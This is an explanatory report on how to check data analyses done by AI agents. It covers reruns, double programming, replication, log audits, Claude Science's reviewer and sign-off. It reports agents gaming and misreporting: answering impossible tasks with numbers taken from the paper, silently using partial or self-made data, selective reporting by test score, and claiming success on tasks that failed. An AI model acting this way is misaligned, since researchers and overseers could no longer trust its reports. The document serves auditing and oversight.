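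Rerunning the script exposes numbers that someone copied wrongly or that came from an earlier version. It can't expose a mistake in the script itself, so the eye study's 5,794 cases would come out as 5,794 again. It also reproduces any result that the agent typed into the script instead of computing. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, searched their agents' scripts for such results. A cruder test is to delete a tenth of the rows and check that the estimates change.

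### When an agent does the rerunning

An agent that reruns other people's code must also recognise when a rerun is impossible. Alizadeh and colleagues' test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, included ten tasks that couldn't be completed because data or code was missing, and both agents did worse on these when they could read the published paper. In a third version, the agents had the paper and a confirmatory request to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

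| Share answered correctly | Files only | Files and paper | Files, paper and confirmatory request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all 221 tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The confirmatory request raised Codex's overall score, largely because Codex gave up much less often. But on the impossible tasks, it now gave an answer 40% of the time instead of reporting that none was possible. When the agents answered such tasks, both gave plausible results based on numbers in the paper.

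Claude scored 100% from the files alone and 70% with the confirmatory request, a drop that Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to the request. But access to the paper had already lowered Claude's score to 63.3%, so the request doesn't seem to have lowered it further. The request probably did lower Codex's score. Ten tasks with three runs each are too few to settle the question for either agent.

Even a paper's title may reveal the expected results to an agent. On an older set of 54 social science tasks, Claude and Codex both scored 100% when titles and researchers' names were visible. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed them, Claude scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. A journal that uses an agent to check a submission should therefore withhold the paper and ask the agent to report what the code produces, rather than to verify the findings.

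### Double programming in clinical trials

When a second analyst recodes an analysis from the plan, it helps to compare the number of patients first, then the variables the code creates, then the estimates, because the first mismatch shows where the two versions diverge.

Organisations that run clinical trials call this double programming. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 48 UK clinical trials units, of which 31 replied. Of those 31, 24 used double programming, mostly for a trial's primary outcome. About a third had someone review the code, and only 7% had another statistician rerun it.

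When two programmers' results differ, one of them has usually forgotten a condition or a detail of the specification, according to Clinical Leader (2025), a trade publication. Agents make this kind of mistake too. The agent in the eye study included the number of injections in its analysis, contrary to the plan. A second programmer who followed the plan would often have got a noticeably different hazard ratio.

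*Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, by Finnemeyer and Phares, describes three weaknesses of double programming from practice in the drug industry. Double programming takes two people to produce one result. The second programmer usually sees the first one's results, and at worst works backwards until the numbers match, copying any errors. Because both programmers start from the same plan and data, they can misunderstand them in the same way.

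Simulated data can expose some of these shared misunderstandings. Grosso and colleagues describe how physicists run their whole analysis on artificial data with a known answer. In a drug trial, someone who understands the question but wrote neither program could create simulated patients for whom the drug has a known effect. If both programs find the same wrong effect, the fault is probably in the plan or in how both programmers read it.

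### Using an agent as the second programmer

Using an agent reduces the work of recoding, and it is easier to withhold the first results from an agent than from a colleague. Kohler and colleagues tested this on 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. A language model turned each paper into a description of its methods and a set of empty results tables. Other agents then received the description, the tables and the data, and wrote the analysis from scratch. In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them.

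With the three most successful agents, 85% to 91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals. With the best agent, more than 80% were also within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. Most errors arose because the paper didn't describe its methods fully. Fewer arose because the agent misunderstood or ignored the description. Recoding therefore tests the plan as well as the code. If two competent programmers get different answers, the plan may have left something unspecified, and the team should resolve that before deciding whose code is right.

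Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used agents on a larger scale in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 published studies, but not the original code, and asked it to test one claim from each. Claude analysed each study five times, at a cost of at most $5 per run.

For 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. In 80% of the other 169, the majority of Claude's five runs reached the published conclusion. Claude's average estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in 24% of studies and within 0.2 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached the published conclusion about as often, and their estimates were slightly closer to the published effects.

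The 24% understates how well the agent reproduced results. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so it worked with data from a later replication, where the effect might really have been different. Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of the studies in Aczel and colleagues' project. The original data were available for most of these, and the agent came closer to the published results:

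| Agreement with the published study | Agent | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.2 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

The agent may have agreed with the published conclusions more often than the human analysts did because it stayed closer to the paper, whereas they were free to choose their own methods. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates. The agent could be more accurate than the analysts, or it could be missing problems that they noticed, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it did better.

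A mismatch doesn't prove there was an error either. Faraday, the agent described in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), failed to replicate several results that its developers were confident were sound. Agents usually fail on harder work. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to turn claims from 12 research areas into working analyses and simulations, and the best agent fully reproduced 14% of 93 tasks. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend using agents for a first screening. In their study, about 34 of the 169 conclusions didn't match, and a person would need to look into each mismatch.

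Some of an agent's errors are easy to catch automatically. In nine of Holtdirk and colleagues' runs, the agent reported one kind of test statistic as another, which implied an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. Their rule of manually reviewing any effect above 10 caught all nine.

### New data and physical experiments

Replicating a result on new data can take almost no extra work if the data already exist, but otherwise it takes as much work as a new study. Like a test on held-out data, replication protects against chance patterns, and it can also show whether the result holds in a different setting. But a replication that reuses the original script repeats any mistakes in it, so an important replication should start with recoding the analysis.

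Replications can easily fail by chance. Suppose a study finds an effect with a p-value of exactly 0.05, and its estimate is exactly right. A second study of the same size has only a 50% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many people as the first study had, and raising it to 90% takes 2.7 times as many.

Comparing a replication's estimate with the original is more informative than asking whether both are significant. Suppose a planned study finds that follow-up calls reduce readmissions by 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0 (p = 0.046), and a replication finds a reduction of 1.2 points with the same standard error (p = 0.23). The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 1.4, so the studies don't conflict. Pooling them gives an estimated reduction of 1.6 points (p = 0.02). But if an AI agent picked the first result out of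 many, that estimate is probably too high, and the replication should be assessed on its own rather than pooled with it.

An experiment can show whether the calls caused the change, because the experimenter decides who gets a call, ideally at random. More data from the same kind of records can't show this. In the radiation example, a lab could switch off the gene CDO1 in some cells and see whether they respond differently from untreated ones. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes an agent called Robin that proposes possible drugs, which human researchers test in the laboratory, and the results inform its next proposals.

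Experiments are usually the slowest and most expensive check, and some would be unethical, such as giving patients a drug that may be killing them. An effect seen in cells may not occur in people. Someone also still has to analyse the results. Google DeepMind points out that agents can write code to operate robots, so the same agent could propose a hypothesis, run the experiment and interpret the data. Its interpretation could be wrong, and would need the same checks as any other analysis.

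### Auditing the log: two AI scientists

None of these checks reveals how many analyses an agent tried before it chose one. To find that out, an auditor has to compare the report with the execution log. Luo and colleagues showed why this matters by auditing Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write the papers.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. In one experiment, the researchers secretly gave the wrong label to 20% or 30% of the test sequences, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%.

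In 5 of 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or created its own dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Its accuracy was 100% in three of those runs, well above what was possible on the real test. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it.

Another experiment tested for selective reporting by having each system choose the best of five candidate studies. At first, the candidate that did best in training and validation also did best on the final test, and AI Scientist v2 chose it 82% of the time. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. AI Scientist v2 now chose the candidate with the best training and validation results only 31.5% of the time, and the one with the worst 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. Choosing a study by its test score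 makes that score misleadingly high, much as p-hacking exaggerates statistical significance.

Shah presented the audit at a research integrity conference in May 2026, and Library Learning Space (2026) summarised the findings as "making up data" and p-hacking. The audit paper is more cautious. It found no sign that either system had trained its methods on the test data or deliberately picked flattering measures of success. In one case, Agent Laboratory created a dataset to speed up prototyping, according to its log, but failing to disclose this still made its paper misleading.

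### What the log adds for a reviewer

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such problems as a reviewer. The results don't show how well human reviewers would do. For each of four problems, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Luo and colleagues planted some of the problems because those problems occurred too rarely on their own.

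| Problem | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with log and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading measure of success | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

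With the paper alone, the reviewer was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the log and code, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the log and code for research that an AI system has carried out.

An automated audit like this can narrow the search for flawed analyses, but it can't establish which ones are flawed. If 10% of analyses are flawed and the overall rates in the table apply, the reviewer will flag about 35 of every 100, and only 8 of those will be flawed. About 2 of the 65 or so that pass will also be flawed. A person would have to examine the flagged ones.

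The developers largely accepted the criticism. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said such systems already carry disclaimers about human oversight. Jeff Clune, who worked on AI Scientist, said the developers don't advocate publishing its output as is. That is fair, but a disclaimer doesn't help someone who reads only the finished paper, where most of the selective reporting was invisible. These systems are now old, and current agents may behave better.

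An auditor should start with the log's basic facts, such as how many analyses the agent ran, which data files it opened, and whether it created any data, because the agent's own summary is a poor substitute. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results once the system required evidence before accepting them. The software that runs the code should also write the log, so that the agent can't leave anything out.

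### Claude Science's reviewer

Claude Science has a built-in reviewer that partially audits Claude's work. It rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record, and checks whether the claims match what ran. Anthropic says it can catch a result that Claude reported without running anything, a number that contradicts the file it came from, or a step in the plan that Claude skipped. It runs automatically on most paid plans, but Pro users have to turn it on.

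The reviewer doesn't rerun the analysis. It can object if a conclusion doesn't follow from the method, but it doesn't judge whether the method was right for the question. If Claude accurately reported that patients on a drug died more often but ignored how ill they were, every claim would still match the record. The reviewer accepts extra criteria, so a user who knows about such a risk can instruct it to check.

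Claude responds to each finding by correcting the work or explaining why the finding doesn't apply. The user should read those explanations, because Claude is in effect deciding whether criticism of its own work is valid.

Claude Science makes other checks easier. It keeps the code, software environment and message history with every figure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). One early user, the epidemiologist Stephen Francis, had his group validate its results independently. Independent validation is stronger evidence than a review that finds no problems, though this example comes from the company's own announcement.

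### How independent is a second check?

Two checks are independent if they tend to miss different errors. A different person has different habits, and separately written code is unlikely to contain the same mistake. New data won't contain the same chance pattern, and a model from another company may not miss the same errors as the first. The checker should also have no stake in the result, unlike a colleague whose bonus depends on it. Asking an agent to confirm a finding can bias the check in a similar way.

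The benefit of independence is easy to calculate. Let m be the share of errors that each check misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each check misses 20% of errors, two independent checks together miss 0.2², or 4%. If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times as many.

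Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for data analyses by AI agents, so the values below are guesses. In each row, the first check misses 20% of errors.

| Second check | Misses alone | Assumed correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 20% | 0.8 | 17% |
| A model from another company | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| A person who is equally good | 20% | 0.2 | 7% |
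| A person who misses twice as many | 40% | 0.2 | 12% |
| A person who misses most errors | 85% | 0.2 | 20% |

On these assumptions, a second run of the same model adds little, because it catches random slips but repeats any consistent misunderstanding. A person can miss twice as many errors as a model from another company and still be just as useful, because they miss different ones. But someone who misses 85% of errors, as teams in the AI replication games did on average, adds almost nothing. A human checker has an advantage only with a specific comparison to make and enough time to make it.

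There is evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. Better models may therefore be worse checks on one another than their accuracy suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

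However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, some model had the correct answer. These were legal questions rather than data analyses, but the result suggests that a team should investigate disagreements between models instead of letting the majority decide.

A team can estimate the correlation between the misses of two of its own checks by planting errors. Suppose it puts 50 known mistakes into old analyses and each check misses 10. If the checks were independent, both would miss about 2 of the mistakes. If they both miss 6, the correlation is 0.5.

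### Why mathematics is different

Formal verification gives mathematicians a nearly ideal check. A computer can use fixed rules to verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The checker doesn't tend to miss the same errors as a language model, and it isn't biased toward accepting the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's own count, about 42% of the main results came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without it might contain errors.

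The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. The mathematician Alex Townsend, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

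After a proof is verified, a person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the manuscript describes, and judge whether the result matters. But these are much smaller jobs than looking for a mistake in hundreds of pages.

Statisticians can also automate parts of their checking. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) presents a system for checking the tables in clinical trial reports. A language model can help interpret the tables' varied wording, but ordinary programs determine whether the numbers are consistent, for instance whether a table's subgroups add up to its total. *StatClaim* (2026) goes further and treats a statistical claim as something to prove from the study's design and protocol.

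Such a proof could show at most that the claim follows from the data and the stated assumptions. It couldn't show that the blood pressure readings were accurate, that the value 999,996 was not an income, or that sicker patients didn't get the drug more often. Because these are facts about the world, a data analysis needs several imperfect checks rather than the one good check that is enough for a proof.

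### Minimum checks for common uses

Gamble and colleagues sort a trial's programs by purpose and ask how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone would notice. A program that only explores the data, without comparing the treatment groups, needs much less checking than one that produces the final result. Finnemeyer and Phares likewise recommend full double programming where errors are both likely and serious, and lighter checks elsewhere.

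The table below applies the same reasoning to agents. Its minimums are judgements, and no study has tested them as a set.

| Use of the result | Minimum checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chart for a lab meeting | Look at the data, count the rows, check the units and label the chart as an agent's work | Nobody, but the presenter is responsible |
| Choosing compounds to test | Rerun the code, see where known active compounds rank and test a few rejected ones | Head of the project |
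| Regular dashboard | Recode the script once, add automatic checks of row counts and ranges, and inspect a random sample | Analyst who maintains it |
| Business decision that is costly to reverse | Have an expert check the cohort and the formula, and recode the key figure | Analyst and decision-maker |
| Published paper | Do all of the above for the main result, rerun everything on a clean machine, audit the log and vary the debatable choices | Every author, including one who checked the agent's work |
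| Claim that others will treat as established | Do everything for a published paper, then replicate on new data, or run an experiment if the claim is about cause | Authors of the original and of the replication |
| Drug dose or main result of a trial | Fix the plan first, have a person recode everything without seeing the first results, audit the log and require other evidence | Trial statistician and independent programmer |
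| Safety test used to release an AI model | Have people outside the release team recompute the results from raw records, read a sample of the runs scored as failures and audit the log | Outside evaluator and the person who approves the release |

### What the record must contain

Finnemeyer and Phares reviewed the guidelines of several drug regulators and found that they rarely prescribe a method of checking. But the guidelines do expect a clear trail from the input data through the code to the results. For an agent's analysis, the record should include:

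- the original data files, and any dataset that the agent created, shortened or simulated
- every request and standing instruction, including earlier wordings that the user abandoned
- the name and version of the model, and the versions of the software it used
- the plan with its date, and every later change with the reason for it
- the full execution log, including crashed runs and analyses that the agent dropped
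- a link from each number in the report to the code that produced it
- each check, with who did it, what they had already seen, what they found and how the team resolved it

The script should write its tables directly into the report where possible. Participants in Gamble and colleagues' workshops considered this best practice, because it prevents copying errors and makes the analysis easier to reconstruct.

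### Who signs

An AI agent can't take responsibility for its work, so a person has to. Clinical trials divide this job among several people. *A template for the authoring of statistical analysis plans* offers standard wording in which an independent programmer validates every program, a senior statistician reviews all the output, and the project statistician files the documentation. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that research teams using AI could appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee the AI's contributions and take responsibility for their integrity.

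A guarantor needs the time and skill to do the checks, and the authority to stop publication. Without these, naming a guarantor only decides in advance who will be blamed for errors. If an error could cause serious harm, the analyst shouldn't be the only one to sign. Whoever decides to act on the result should also sign for that use, because the analyst may not know about it.

A signature is most useful when the signer states what they did. "Reviewed and approved" could mean anything from a week's work to a glance at the abstract. A statement such as "I recoded the main result from the plan before seeing the first estimate, and got the same 5,978 cases" lets later readers see which checks they can rely on and which are still missing.
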